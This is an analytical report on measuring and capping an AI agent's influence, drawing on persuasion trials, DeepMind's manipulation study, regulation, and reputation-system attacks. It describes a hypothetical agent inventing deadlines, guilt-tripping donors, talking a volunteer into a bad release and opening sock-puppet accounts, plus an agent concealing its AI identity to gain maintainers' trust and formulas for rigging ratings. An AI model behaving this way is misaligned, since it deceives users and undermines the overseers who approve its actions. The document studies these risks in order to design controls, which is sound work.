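| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; chose the topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
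| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the 56 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Written instructions | About 13 |

Most of the human groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then used more facts, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that any of the 275 persuaders in the first two studies could beat the average for AI.

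The most useful result for a cap comes from a test that limited the AI to roughly human message lengths and reply times. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The number of checkable factual claims in each conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75 per cent, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

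This trial is one of the few to measure a link between influence and something software can limit. A harness can cut off a message at 55 words and delay it by 92 seconds without any information about the agent's goals. But these limits removed only about 30 per cent of the AI's effect. It still moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as the coached debaters did. The trial also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. And a 55-word limit would make the library agent much worse at explaining how to fix a bug.

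In the fourth study, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The gap of 14.7 pence is well established, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The sacrifice was also small, since participants were giving away part of a bonus they hadn't expected.

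### Why a cap on attitudes would not limit actions

The volunteers care more about what people do than about how they rate a statement. A study of petitions suggests that attitudes and actions don't move together closely enough for ratings to serve as a proxy, and that capping the agent's effect on ratings would therefore fail to cap its effect on actions.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Each participant talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model had instructions to get participants to sign a real petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a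 separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, talking with a persuasive AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and other strategies, the increase was 19.7 points. The share who directed a donation to the organisation behind the petition also rose, by 11.3 points in the first experiment and 6.1 in the second.

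The researchers then compared the effects on signing the petition with the effects on support for it, and neither experiment showed a correlation distinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment, which has 15 data points, and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, which has 8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

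Even if the correlation isn't zero, a cap on attitude change fails if an agent has one way of getting people to act that barely changes their opinions. The second experiment found at least one. Effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations and were too small to detect for some strategies, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 percentage points. An agent using a strategy with no detectable effect on support could stay under almost any cap on attitude change and still get about one more person in six to sign.

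Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The best strategy for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among the others, which included asking for a series of growing commitments and helping people plan when and how to act. A cap on message length seems to work by reducing the number of facts in a conversation, so it may do little to help the volunteers against an agent that is asking people to act.

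Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation is that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. The library agent could similarly persuade users who like the idea of automatic updates, but have never switched them on, to do so. A survey of opinions before and after would show almost no change, even if hundreds of machines began installing whatever the agent released.

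### Multiplying exposures by the effect of each

A trial measures the effect of one conversation. The obvious way to turn it into a meter for a running agent is to multiply:

people changed = number of exposures × effect per exposure.

To use invented numbers, suppose an agent has one conversation with each of a million people and raises each person's chance of taking some action by 2 percentage points. The agent has then changed what 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 people did. This calculation works only if the effect is on whether people take an action or change sides. If the 2 points are on a rating scale, the product isn't a number of people.

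Tappin makes a good argument for concentrating on the number of exposures in his December 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. He points out that some online content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If he is right, most of the difference between a harmless campaign and a powerful one comes from the number of exposures, which an operator can count.

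A guarantee, though, requires the maximum effect per exposure, and a trial supplies only an average. The only certain maximum is 100 points, so a cap of a million conversations limits the agent to changing a million people directly. That limit is correct but fifty times the estimate. Using the estimate instead requires several assumptions, and the dangerous ones are those that could make it too low.

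One assumption is that the people the agent talks to respond like the people in the trial. Participants in both of the 2026 studies came from an online panel and had agreed to take part. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly hostile to a proposal and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, so the result depends on who is in the trial. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. The library agent's users have already had three weeks of good answers from it, so a trial with strangers may underestimate its influence.

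The participants were also paid for their attention. Outside a study, most people would ignore an invitation to a 14-minute discussion of public policy, so if the volunteers count every message sent as a full conversation, the total will probably be too high. Chen and colleagues stress that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimate that chatbots could persuade voters for $48 to $74 each, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. At those prices, the agent's $50 for promotion would persuade about one person. But the agent doesn't have to buy the attention of users who write to it for help, so the price doesn't limit what it can get them to do.

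Multiplication also leaves out people who hear the message second-hand. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 61 million users a message encouraging them to vote. Researchers estimated that it brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through friends. A meter that counted only the people who saw the message would have missed most of its effect.

Other listeners' reactions can also change the direct effect. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. Some groups included a second AI as a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded and less when it stayed unconvinced. The effect of a post on the library's forum therefore depends partly on who replies to it, which a trial of the post alone would not measure.

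An agent's effect on opinions tends to fade, which helps the operator. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had discussed policy with a persuader 5 to 10 months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated the proposals again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A running total that never subtracts anything will therefore overstate how many people still hold the opinion. But actions can have lasting results even after the persuasion fades. When the researchers offered participants in the charity study a new pound about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Likewise, if the agent persuades a volunteer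 to approve a bad release, the volunteer's later change of mind doesn't undo the release.

The last assumption, that the effects of repeated contact don't build up, is almost untested. A million conversations could be with a million people or with 50,000 people who have twenty each. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether two articles from a partisan news outlet, a week apart, have more effect than one. Their estimate for Fox News was so imprecise that two articles could have had anything from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They calculate that even if the second article worked as well as the first, a proper test would need between 11,000 and 33,000 people, depending on its design. Repetition can also backfire. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Support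 for action rose among people well disposed towards scientific authority and fell among those who weren't.

The estimate of 20,000 could therefore be too high or too low. Spread between people and build-up over time are the two errors that would invalidate a guarantee, and they are the hardest to measure.

### Holding out some users at random

A better estimate would come from the agent's own users, but a working agent has no control group. The volunteers can create one by withholding the agent's messages from some users chosen at random. They should choose these users on the mail server, where the agent can't see or change the selection.

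Suppose the library has 2,000 users and the volunteers withhold one announcement from half of them. Of the users who receive it, 12 per cent install the release, compared with 10 per cent of the others. (These numbers are also invented.) The best estimate of the effect is 2 percentage points, or 20 extra installs among the 1,000 recipients. But groups of this size differ by chance, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.7 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or nearly 5 points. To detect a 2-point effect reliably, the volunteers would need about 3,800 users in each group.

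Even very large holdouts can be inconclusive. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, some of whom were randomly assigned to see a shop's advertisements. Only 64 per cent of the assigned group saw one. The assigned group's purchases were 3 per cent higher overall than the control group's, but a simple comparison couldn't rule out chance.

Unlike the other ways of estimating influence, a holdout provides a statistical upper limit, which is the top of its margin of error. In the example, the volunteers could be fairly confident that the announcement added no more than about 47 installations among the 1,000 people who received it. That limit covers only the net effect of one announcement on one action across the group, and it can be calculated only afterward. It would also be too low if users in the control group read about the release on the forum.

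A holdout leaves some users without the agent's help. If the agent answers only half of the questions, the volunteers have to answer the rest or leave people stuck. Holding out fewer users leaves fewer people without help but makes the result less precise. With 200 of the 2,000 held out, the margin of error grows to about 4.5 points. For a security repair, a holdout would leave people exposed to attack so that the volunteers could measure an email's effect.

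An experiment can delay a message for the control group instead of withholding it. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a campaign for governor of Texas that was about to buy television and radio advertising across the state randomly chose which areas got the advertisements early and which got them late. The late areas served as a control group until their advertisements began. The volunteers could similarly send an announcement to a random half of users on Monday, compare installations between the two halves on Wednesday night, and send it to the rest on Thursday. Every user would get the announcement, but the comparison would measure only its effect over the first few days.

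These designs don't work for the people whose decisions matter most. There may be only two or three volunteers who can approve a release or hand over a password, and the agent needs to persuade just one of them once. Randomly dividing so few people into groups doesn't produce a useful average.

So the volunteers can meter only the first factor in the multiplication. Their servers can count the agent's messages, the words in each, the recipients and the minutes each conversation lasts, and can block further messages once the agent reaches a limit. The volunteers have to use trials and holdouts to estimate the effect of each message and whatever users pass on to one another. A trial also counts people the agent informed and people it manipulated in the same total.

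The library agent's list now also limits how many different people it may write to in 30 days and how many messages each may receive. Requests for things such as money, an installation or an approval may be at most 100 words long, while technical answers have no such limit. Announcements go to a random half of users three days before the rest, except announcements of security repairs, which go to everyone at once. The volunteers record the difference between the halves as an estimate of the agent's influence and don't treat it as a cap.

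## Separating manipulation from persuasion

Suppose the library agent persuades 400 users to install a security repair by explaining the fault accurately, and gets one volunteer to approve a release by inventing a deadline. An influence meter that only counted changed decisions would record 401. A cap of 100 could block most of the accurate explanations and still allow the invented deadline. Teaching, sound advice and safety warnings all change what people believe or do, so a tight cap on all influence would forbid much of what the volunteers want from the agent. A useful meter therefore has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion as well as count changed decisions.

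The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs, and manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The two are easy to tell apart in extreme cases, but philosophers disagree about what distinguishes them, and some ordinary messages count as manipulation under one philosopher's test but not under another's.

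### Four tests applied to a request for money

Suppose the agent wants a user to donate 20 dollars, and could send any of these messages:

- **The budget.** Hosting costs 40 dollars a month and the project has 60 dollars left. The agent chose these facts because they are what a donor would need to know.
- **The deadline.** The server will shut down tonight unless the user gives. The agent made this up.
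- **The guilt trip.** The user has relied on unpaid volunteers for six years and ought to be ashamed. The agent adds that it is saying this because guilt makes people pay.
- **The best earner.** A true story about a hospital that uses the library. The agent tried ten appeals on other users and kept the one that raised the most, without regard to whether it was a good reason to give.

According to the oldest test, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulators as often using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past careful thought. The guilt trip counts as manipulation under this test if the user pays only to stop feeling guilty. The deadline is harder to classify, because a user who believes it may reason well from a false premise. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful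 Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by counting misrepresentation as a way of getting round informed reasoning. The philosopher Moti Gorin raised a more basic objection in 2014, arguing that manipulators don't always threaten rationality, since they can offer people good reasons.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) uses a similar definition that also requires the influence to be intentional and to exploit a weakness in how the person makes decisions. The deadline counts as manipulation because it works only while the user doesn't know the agent invented it. The guilt trip doesn't, because the agent announces what it is doing. Many people would still call it manipulative, which is the usual objection to the test.

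Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to put someone in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. The deadline produces a false belief. Whether the guilt trip is manipulative depends on whether the user has anything to feel guilty about, which is debatable because the volunteers chose to give their work away. In Noggle's original 1996 version, a mental state is faulty if it falls short of the influencer's own standards, so someone who sincerely thinks the user should feel ashamed isn't manipulating anyone. That version is hard to apply to an AI agent because it is unclear whether an agent has such standards.

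Michael Klenk disputes the hidden-influence view in his 2022 paper, *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*. He argues that manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person good reasons. The best earner is manipulative by this test, even though every word of it is true.

| Message | Bypasses reason | Hidden | Faulty mental state | Indifferent to reasons |
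|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | No | No | No | No |
| Deadline | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guilt trip | Yes | No | If the guilt is undeserved | Yes |
| Best earner | No | Disputed | No | Yes |

The budget message passes all four tests, but the tests give different results for every other message. They also require different evidence. For the hidden-influence test, the volunteers would have to find out what the user understood. For Noggle's test, they need to know the facts, such as whether the server is really about to close. For Klenk's, they need to know how the agent chose its words, which the text alone can't show. The volunteers do partly control that choice, however. If they tell the agent to raise as much money as possible and let it experiment on users, it will probably fail Klenk's test even if it never writes anything false.

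### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the largest study so far of manipulative language and its effects together. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and cite Susser, Noggle and Klenk in support, although the three disagree about cases like those above. They also distinguish process harm, the attempt to undermine someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs when the attempt succeeds and the person ends up worse off. They consider the attempt wrong even if it fails.

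The study had 10,101 participants in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Software randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the steered condition, participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the unsteered condition, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Conversations in both conditions lasted at least five exchanges. The control group read a set of cards instead.

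These cards also argued for one side, so the results show how much more effective the model was than a one-sided leaflet. The earlier persuasion trials instead compared the model with a conversation about something unrelated.

Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The policy groups considered questions such as police use of facial recognition, then had the chance to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to charity. The finance groups divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds or dollars, or a comparable sum in rupees, between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a real bonus the same way. The health groups chose between two food supplements and could spend some of their bonus on a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

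### How the researchers counted manipulation

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, which they chose with the help of outside experts:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or vilifying a group of outsiders
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

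A second language model read each reply and marked any cues it found. The score is the share of replies with at least one cue. In the policy experiments, this was 30.3 per cent for the steered model and 8.8 per cent for the unsteered one, so an agent with a persuasive goal can produce manipulative language without being asked to. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide, the share was 1.9 per cent. The simulated rates for the steered and unsteered models were 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, both higher than in real conversations, so a test with simulated users may not predict how often an agent will manipulate real ones.

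On clear examples, the judge agreed with the experts 94.8 per cent of the time and found 93.8 per cent of the cues. On a harder set of borderline replies, its accuracy against human raters was only 57.3 per cent. The researchers report that experts agreed more with the judge than with laypeople, but agreement was low in both cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople. These figures come from a small number of deliberately difficult replies, so they understate how well the judge does in general. They still show that people have no settled standard for correcting the judge on hard cases.

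Some of the definitions would also catch messages that the volunteers want the agent to send. The definition of false urgency covers pressing people to act by emphasising a limited time, but doesn't require the time limit to be invented. It might therefore cover a warning that attackers are already exploiting a fault and that users should install the repair today. The judge would need to know whether the attacks are real, which it can't determine from the wording of the message.

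### Why more manipulation didn't mean more success

The percentages below come from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards. "Moved further" covers people who started neutral or on the same side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Unsteered model | Steered model |
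|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave away some of the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: moved further | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: moved further | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

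In the policy experiments, the steered model used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the unsteered one, but the share of people who changed sides was only about 3 points higher. The margin of error was about 6 points either way, so the extra cues may have helped a little or not at all. Across all three subjects, the researchers compared the two versions of the model on twelve outcomes and found a detectable difference on three, all in favour of the steered model. One was in finance and two were in health, where the steered model was much better at getting people to change sides.

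Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict whether the model succeeds. The evidence is strongest in the policy experiments, because the researchers checked the judge only on policy conversations and didn't count cues in the other two subjects. Steering clearly mattered in health, but nobody knows how many cues the steered model used there.

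They also found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change their beliefs when it vilified outsiders or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

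The results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to sign up or pay, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A test on British participants would therefore be unreliable for predicting how the library's users respond if they live all over the world.

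### Two meters that can't replace each other

A count of manipulative cues can be high even when the agent has no effect, as when it sends guilt trips to 1,000 users and they all ignore them. The effect can also be large when the count is zero. For example, the agent might give 1,000 users an accurate account of a fault, and 300 might install the repair. The volunteers may want to prevent even guilt trips that never work, and to limit how many machines run new code even if every argument for installing it was honest.

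Software can count the cues in a message before the agent sends it, but an operator can measure the message's effect only after people have responded. The count is therefore one of the few measures of social influence that an operator can act on in time.

Multiplying the agent's extra donations by the share of its emails with manipulative cues is not a reliable way to estimate how many donations are due to manipulation. If the emails bring in 100 extra donations and the judge finds cues in 9 per cent of the emails, the result is nine manipulated donations. But this assumes that an email with cues brings in as many extra donations as one without, which the correlations for guilt and fear give reason to doubt. It also assumes that an email without cues is honest, which isn't true of the best earner if Klenk is right. To find the actual number, the volunteers would have to send manipulative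 emails to some users and honest ones to others, then compare the results, and they could hardly justify doing that to their own users.

### How laws and companies draw the line

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting certain vulnerabilities. These bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, which the Act doesn't define with a number.

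A user who gives 20 dollars because of the invented deadline has probably not suffered significant harm, so the ban might well not apply. Yet the same message sent to 2,000 users could take 40,000 dollars in total. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. They set a lower threshold than the Act's partly for that reason, and partly because they couldn't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. For a cap-based guarantee, a harm threshold is also circular in the same way as Bhati's risk budget.

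The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, with particular attention to influence over large populations or important decision-makers. Developers set their own risk levels under the code.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has such a level. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities are enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the first version that September. The current wording, from April 2026, gives no number for "substantially" and calls the level exploratory because research is at an early stage. For models that reach it, the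 framework recommends security against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Google DeepMind argues against stronger protection on the grounds that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

OpenAI has gone in the opposite direction. The first version of its safety framework tracked persuasion as a risk, graded from low to critical, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It didn't say which of these conditions persuasion fails. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

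The last condition is the most likely reason, since Google DeepMind also cites the slow pace of the harm. That reasoning suits campaigns to change public opinion, which opponents have time to answer, much better than it suits an agent with access to a few important people. For example, a volunteer can approve a harmful software release in seconds, and thousands of machines may install it before anyone notices.

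OpenAI handles persuasion in other ways. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and relies on its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised this document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. The company said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. The safety framework may also change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation.

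| Rule | What it covers | Numerical threshold for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | None |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale manipulation as a risk to assess | None; developers set their own levels |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour with severe results | None |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Persuasion no longer included | None |

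None of these rules gives the volunteers a figure to copy. The companies' frameworks also assess a model's abilities around its release, so they set no limit on what one agent may do over 30 days. A model could be well below Google DeepMind's level and still talk one tired volunteer into approving a bad release.

The library agent's list allows no amount of manipulation. Whenever the agent asks for money, an installation or an approval, a separate model checks the request for the eight cues and holds any message it flags until a volunteer has read it. Deadlines and financial figures in these requests must come from a page that only the volunteers can edit, and the agent may not choose its appeals by testing which ones raise the most money. The volunteers keep the number of flagged messages separate from their estimate of the agent's influence, and they don't treat zero flags as proof that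 the agent hasn't manipulated anyone.

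## Accounting for trust, reputation and human attention

An agent can build up influence without manipulating anyone. Users' trust in the library agent's releases is a stock, because the agent can build it up through honest work and draw on it later for any purpose. The volunteers' attention is also a stock, which refills each week as they find more time and which the agent draws on with every question it asks.

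Somebody has to record a stock's balance before anyone can cap it. Banks do this for money, but an agent's reputation may be recorded by a website, on a public ledger or not at all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation can control every agent it runs, but no central authority governs the agents that meet on the open internet.

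### How false identities break a rating

The simplest record of trust is a rating. People who have dealt with an agent each give it a score, and software averages the scores. Even if every score is honest, the average is a poor record of whether an agent has exploited people's trust. Suppose an agent scores 100 out of 100 on each of 99 small jobs, then cheats a customer on a large one and gets a 0. Its average is still 99. A single score also covers every field at once, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, warn that an agent can earn a reputation in one field and abuse it in another.

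A dishonest party can do much more damage by submitting ratings under many names. The computer scientist John Douceur analysed this in 2002 and called it the Sybil attack, after a book about a woman said to have many personalities. He considered a network whose members know one another only through messages. A member can test whether newcomers are separate parties by asking each to do something demanding, such as a long calculation. If the tests all happen at once, a cheat with the computing power of ten ordinary members can pass as ten newcomers. If the tests happen at different times, it can do them one after another and pass as any number. Douceur concluded that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

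The number of identities an agent controls is therefore itself a resource. The volunteers gave the library agent one forum account, but if it can open more, it can praise its own releases under different names.

### Ratings of AI agents on public ledgers

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and publishing ratings of them on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It came into use on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on all three up to 13 May.

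| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

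Most of the registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent have no link to a file describing the agent, and on BNB Smart Chain most have a valid file that lists no service. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of the number of working agents.

The researchers flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts could be traced back to the same original source of money. Strangers may also share a source, so the percentages measure how many reviewers look suspicious. The ratings themselves also look suspicious. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account.

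Averaging makes the problem worse. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The registry accepts ratings as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this particular attack, but an attacker could still reach the target by submitting top ratings. The number needed is

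k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up.

For example, an agent with ratings of 80 and 90 has an average of 85, and one more rating of 100 would raise it to 90 (2 × 5/10 = 1). Xiong and colleagues took 90 as the threshold for trust and found that one top rating would lift the median agent over it on each blockchain. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed no more than five top ratings. Most agents need so few because they have few ratings to begin with, only two on average on Ethereum.

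Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, which no single extreme value can control. But three false ratings are enough to determine the median if an agent has two honest ones, so the registry would also have to limit each party's share of the ratings.

The standard's designers warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect users to choose which reviewers to count. According to Xiong and colleagues, the systems that would help users choose don't exist yet. The sums at stake were small. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, although that is still 259 times the cost of a false rating.

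### Ratings based on payments

False ratings would be harder to produce if each one cost real money. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate ratings from completed payments. They work at Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar agents mostly use for these payments.

Suppose the library agent has paid 4 dollars to a hosting company and now needs a service that scans code for faults. Another customer has paid 8 dollars to the same hosting company and 8 dollars to a scanning service. In the simplest version of Anduin, the scanner's rating is the largest amount that could flow from the library agent to the hosting company, then to the other customer, and then to the scanner. The smallest payment along the way limits the flow, so the rating is 4.

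A fraudster can invent a thousand customers for a fake scanner and have them pay it any amount, since the fraudster keeps the money. But these customers count toward the scanner's rating only if they have also paid a company that the library agent already uses, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back. If the fraudster spends 10 dollars there, the scanner's rating can't exceed 10, however many fake customers it has. This limit holds for all three versions of Anduin.

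Ramji and colleagues tested their method, Anduin, on 66 million payments that agents made between March and August 2026, worth 6.1 million dollars in total. Using the payments up to 21 June, they tried to predict which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next. The most accurate version of Anduin ranked the right provider first for 22.8 per cent of buyers, out of an average of 381 candidates. A standard method, which counts the customers that a candidate shares with the buyer's existing providers, did about as well at 23.2 per cent, but the two methods differed in how much it would cost to cheat them.

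| What the attacker wants | Cost when counting shared customers | Cost with Anduin | Anduin cost as a share of the targeted buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 | 20% |
| A place in the top five for all of them | $138 | $1,661 | 4% |
| A place in the top 25 for all of them | $50 | $554 | 1.3% |
| First place for the biggest spender only | $1.86 | $291 | 2.3% |

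The 20 per cent figure is therefore the cost of the most ambitious attack. A fraudster who wants only to reach the top five, or to deceive only the richest buyer, pays a much smaller share.

Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and a new provider has no rating until somebody tries it. If several agents pay from one account, their histories get mixed up. The test covers only the 813 buyers, out of 136,646, that went on to pay an established provider that was new to them.

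The bound also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the fraudster. A provider that serves people well for months and then cheats them has received payments from honest customers, so the bound doesn't limit its rating. This matters most for a cap on an agent, because the library agent would also earn its users' trust by serving them well.

Ramji and colleagues also counted the separate days on which a customer paid a provider, and this count predicted buyers' choices better than the amounts did (25.5 per cent). They left it out of the table of attack costs because a day has no price in dollars. The count has a true upper bound for an agent with a fixed term, since an agent that works for 30 days can't collect more than 30 such days from any one user. However, the bound applies to the length of the relationship, and a user might trust the agent completely after three days.

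In AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues designed, the credit available between agents falls during a purchase, whereas a rating normally doesn't fall when someone relies on it. This makes trust a quantity that software can cap, but only for payments. AgentValve also requires a set of accounts that everyone trusts at the start, so it still depends on the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary.

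A dishonest buyer can also attack such a system by purchasing from honest sellers and then making false complaints, which destroys credit between honest agents. AgentValve limits the damage by restricting the length of a chain of credit. If a chain may have at most five links, an attacker can destroy at most 4 dollars of honest credit for each dollar it has paid to honest sellers.

### Trust that no score records

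Open-source projects rely mostly on trust that isn't recorded in any registry. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes accepted contributions as "a kind of currency". GitHub does keep a public record of these contributions, on contributors' profiles, where recruiters and hiring managers look for them.

In February 2026, an AI agent built up a record of accepted code contributions under the name Kai Gritun. In about two weeks, it submitted 103 contributions to 95 projects, 22 of which accepted changes. Its profile didn't disclose that it was an AI. The agent also emailed maintainers seeking paid work and cited its accepted contributions as proof of competence, as Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*.

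None of the projects could have noticed this from its own records, because most of them received a single contribution. GitHub had the total, and the agent's operator could also have counted the contributions. A cap of ten a week would have slowed the agent down, but the count would not have shown how much trust the agent had gained. Nearly all of that trust came from the 23 changes that projects accepted, and nobody could tell in advance which ones those would be.

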